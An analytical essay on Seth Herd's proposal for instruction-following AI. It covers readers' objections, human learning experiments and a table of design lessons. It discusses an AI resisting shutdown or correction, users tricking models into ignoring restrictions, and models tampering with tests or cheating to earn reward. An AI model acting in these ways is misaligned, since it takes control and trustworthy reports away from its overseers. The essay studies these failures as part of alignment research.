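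The first problem Herd lists is that an AI may resist new orders. If its main goal is to carry out its latest instruction, such as fetching coffee, then changing the instruction or turning the AI off would make it fail, so a capable AI would have a reason to prevent both. Herd suggests making future instructions the top priority, but the AI would still have a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't follow future instructions once it is off. Herd therefore proposes ranking the goals, with shutting down when told to first, staying open to new instructions second, and carrying out the latest instruction third. Herd admits this feels like a clumsy fix, but points out that current language models are fairly good at ranking goals.

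The next problem is deciding whose instructions the agent should follow. The person in charge might die, someone might impersonate them, or members of a group might give conflicting orders. Users can also trick language models into ignoring their restrictions, and stronger training to follow instructions could make a model more willing to obey those users.

Some people will give foolish or malicious orders, which a perfectly obedient AI would carry out, and the danger grows as more people control powerful AIs. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Herd concluded that humanity might survive if a few governments controlled a handful of such systems, though perhaps not indefinitely. According to *My research agenda and work* (2026), Herd has since shifted substantially back towards hoping for AI that shares human values because of this worry.

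Finally, developers train models to follow instructions, but also to predict text, solve hard problems and refuse harmful requests. An AI with a lasting memory could think about how these goals fit together, remember its conclusions and act on them later. Herd finds it hard to predict which goal would take priority.

### The replies to Herd

One reader objected that instruction-following only seems to avoid the problem of values. People want an AI that does what they mean, and working out what someone means requires knowing what they value, so an AI that did this perfectly might be no different from one that shared that person's values. Herd agreed about the perfect case but argued that instruction-following tolerates more mistakes before an AI reaches that point, because the person can explain further and the AI can ask.

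Another reader doubted that there is always one right answer to learn. When someone keeps trying and failing to quit smoking, an AI could treat either the smoking or the attempts to quit as the mistake. Asking the person would help, but people's answers about what they want can also be wrong.

Another objection is that an AI following its user's instructions could harm other people. Developers already have to train models to refuse some requests, and there will be more ways to harm others as AI gets more capable. No list of banned actions could cover them all, so the AI would have to weigh the harm for itself, which requires understanding human values. Herd accepted that developers might combine following instructions with acting on human values, but expected them to give instructions priority so that they could still correct the AI.

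Another critic said Herd had left out the main difficulty, which is whether training can give an AI the intended goal at all. Herd replied that the omission was deliberate, because the post was about what could go wrong even if training basically worked. That is a reasonable limit for one post, but it means the list of problems can't show that instruction-following is easy to achieve.

*Machines of Faithful Obedience* also argues for obedient AI and discusses the risks that would remain if developers achieved it.

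Herd uses neuroscience mainly to predict which abilities, such as memory and planning, developers will add to language models. He does not base his case for instruction-following on research into how people learn from instructions, which is a little surprising because he co-wrote a paper with Huang that cites Doll and colleagues' work on false instructions. The experiments with symbols and card decks therefore do not directly support or undermine his argument.

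### How far does the analogy go?

People and language models both learn to follow instructions partly through reward. They develop this tendency over a long period of learning, and a new reward can conflict with it.

Developers can change a model's preferences in ways that nobody can change a person's. They can choose the reward, change the parameters, and copy the model before a change to compare the versions afterwards. Rigoli describes people also taking on new goals by adopting what others seek, but an experimenter can't give a participant a new reward function and then undo the change if it goes badly.

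The laboratory tasks are also very small. Participants choose between symbols or cards for an hour or so, and a wrong choice costs them a few cents or nothing. None of the learners in the table plans ahead about its own instructions, so none could try to prevent a correction. The human models therefore provide no evidence about Herd's first problem, which may be the most serious one for a capable AI.

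The models might also be wrong about people. Palminteri and colleagues took earlier findings to mean that an instruction changes how people process outcomes, whereas Tardiff and colleagues, in a later comparison, found more support for a bias at the moment of choice. Collins's work also raises the possibility that people hardly use running values in some tasks. The figures in the table of four learners don't depend on whether the models describe people correctly. They follow from the equations and would hold for any machine built on them.

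A language model, however, has no separate stores for beliefs, rewards and choices that a developer could inspect. The same parameters process the instruction and the evidence and produce the answer, so a developer can aim an instruction at one of the four places but can't easily check where it took effect.

With those limits in mind, the design lessons have very different support:

| Design lesson | Status | Main support |
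| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward compliance as well as correct answers | Tested in machines | Ren and colleagues' training raised instruction-following scores and kept average reasoning scores level |
| Test the agent without its usual instructions | Tested in machines | Models cheated more when prompts had no warning |
| Let the agent learn how reliable its adviser is | Tested in machines | Asmar and Kochenderfer's simulated agents beat agents that obeyed a poor adviser blindly |
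| After a correction, check several kinds of behaviour | Suggested by human data | Atlas and colleagues found that the amygdala did not follow announcements |
| Show the agent early on when advice fails | Suggested by human data | Pilditch and Custers found that a claim had a lasting effect only if early results supported it |
| Record what the agent hears separately from what it sees | Speculative | Arithmetic for a Bayesian learner |
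| Rank shutdown above new instructions, and those above the current task | Speculative | Herd's proposal |
| Have the agent report when evidence contradicts an instruction | Speculative | A conflict signal in Huang and colleagues' brain model |

### Two opposite failures

An agent can fail by silently following an instruction that the evidence shows is wrong. People in the symbol task came close to doing this, though nobody had asked them to report problems. An agent can also fail by dropping a valid instruction because something else brings more reward, as models do when they tamper with tests.

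If developers train an agent to set aside instructions that look mistaken, it may also set aside instructions that are merely inconvenient. But if they train it to obey every instruction, it will carry out the mistaken ones too.

It helps to distinguish the factual claims in an instruction from its commands. "Use this test, because it catches more faults" includes a factual claim, and an agent has evidence against that claim if it sees the test repeatedly miss faults. "Don't edit the test file" is a command with no claim about which actions earn reward. If editing the file earns more reward, that isn't evidence that the ban was a mistake, and may well be the reason someone wrote it.

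Most of the human experiments don't separate commands from claims about what works. Shimoff and Matthews told students that they must press slowly and also that pressing fast wouldn't work. When the payoffs changed, students could learn from their points that the claim was now false, but they had still been told to press slowly. A student who kept pressing slowly may have failed to learn, or may just have been following the command. The false statements in the symbol task were only claims, so we can't learn much from its results about when people give up a command, or when they should.

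Getting an agent to report its disagreement is easier than fixing either kind of behaviour, because it can object to an instruction while still following it. Shimoff and Matthews asked students to write down their guesses about what earned points, and would not otherwise have known that some had worked it out. So a designer shouldn't assume that an obedient agent's evidence agrees with the instruction. Asking the agent doesn't fully solve the problem, though, as the UK's AI Security Institute found when it asked models about their own cheating.

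In Colas and colleagues' game, the model avoided the harmless blocks it had been wrongly warned about, so it had no evidence against the warning to report. An agent can object to a false warning only if it can test the warning safely or has other evidence that bears on it.

Where evidence does build up, the designer has to decide how much should trigger a report. Suppose one option wins 70% of the time and another wins 30%, and an adviser correctly identifies the better one 99% of the time. The agent reports a problem once it has seen three more results against the advice than for it. If the advice is wrong, this takes 7.5 results on average. If the advice is right, a run of bad luck will still trigger a report about 8% of the time. Out of 100 pieces of advice, the agent would send about nine reports, and only one would concern a real mistake.

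If the agent waits for a margin of six, it sends fewer than two reports per 100, and more than half of them are justified. But it follows wrong advice for an average of 15 results before reporting it. Waiting makes sense if each mistake does little harm, but an agent that could do serious damage in the meantime should report sooner, even though most of its warnings will be false alarms.

Someone also has to receive the report. The reader who raised the problem of harm to others suggested letting models report worrying requests to the company that runs them. A report would trigger a closer automated review, and accounts reported unusually often would also get a human review. Herd agreed that this would be a cheap partial remedy for misuse. Agents could report mistaken instructions in a similar way, but those reports should go first to the person who gave the instruction, who may know something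 the agent doesn't.
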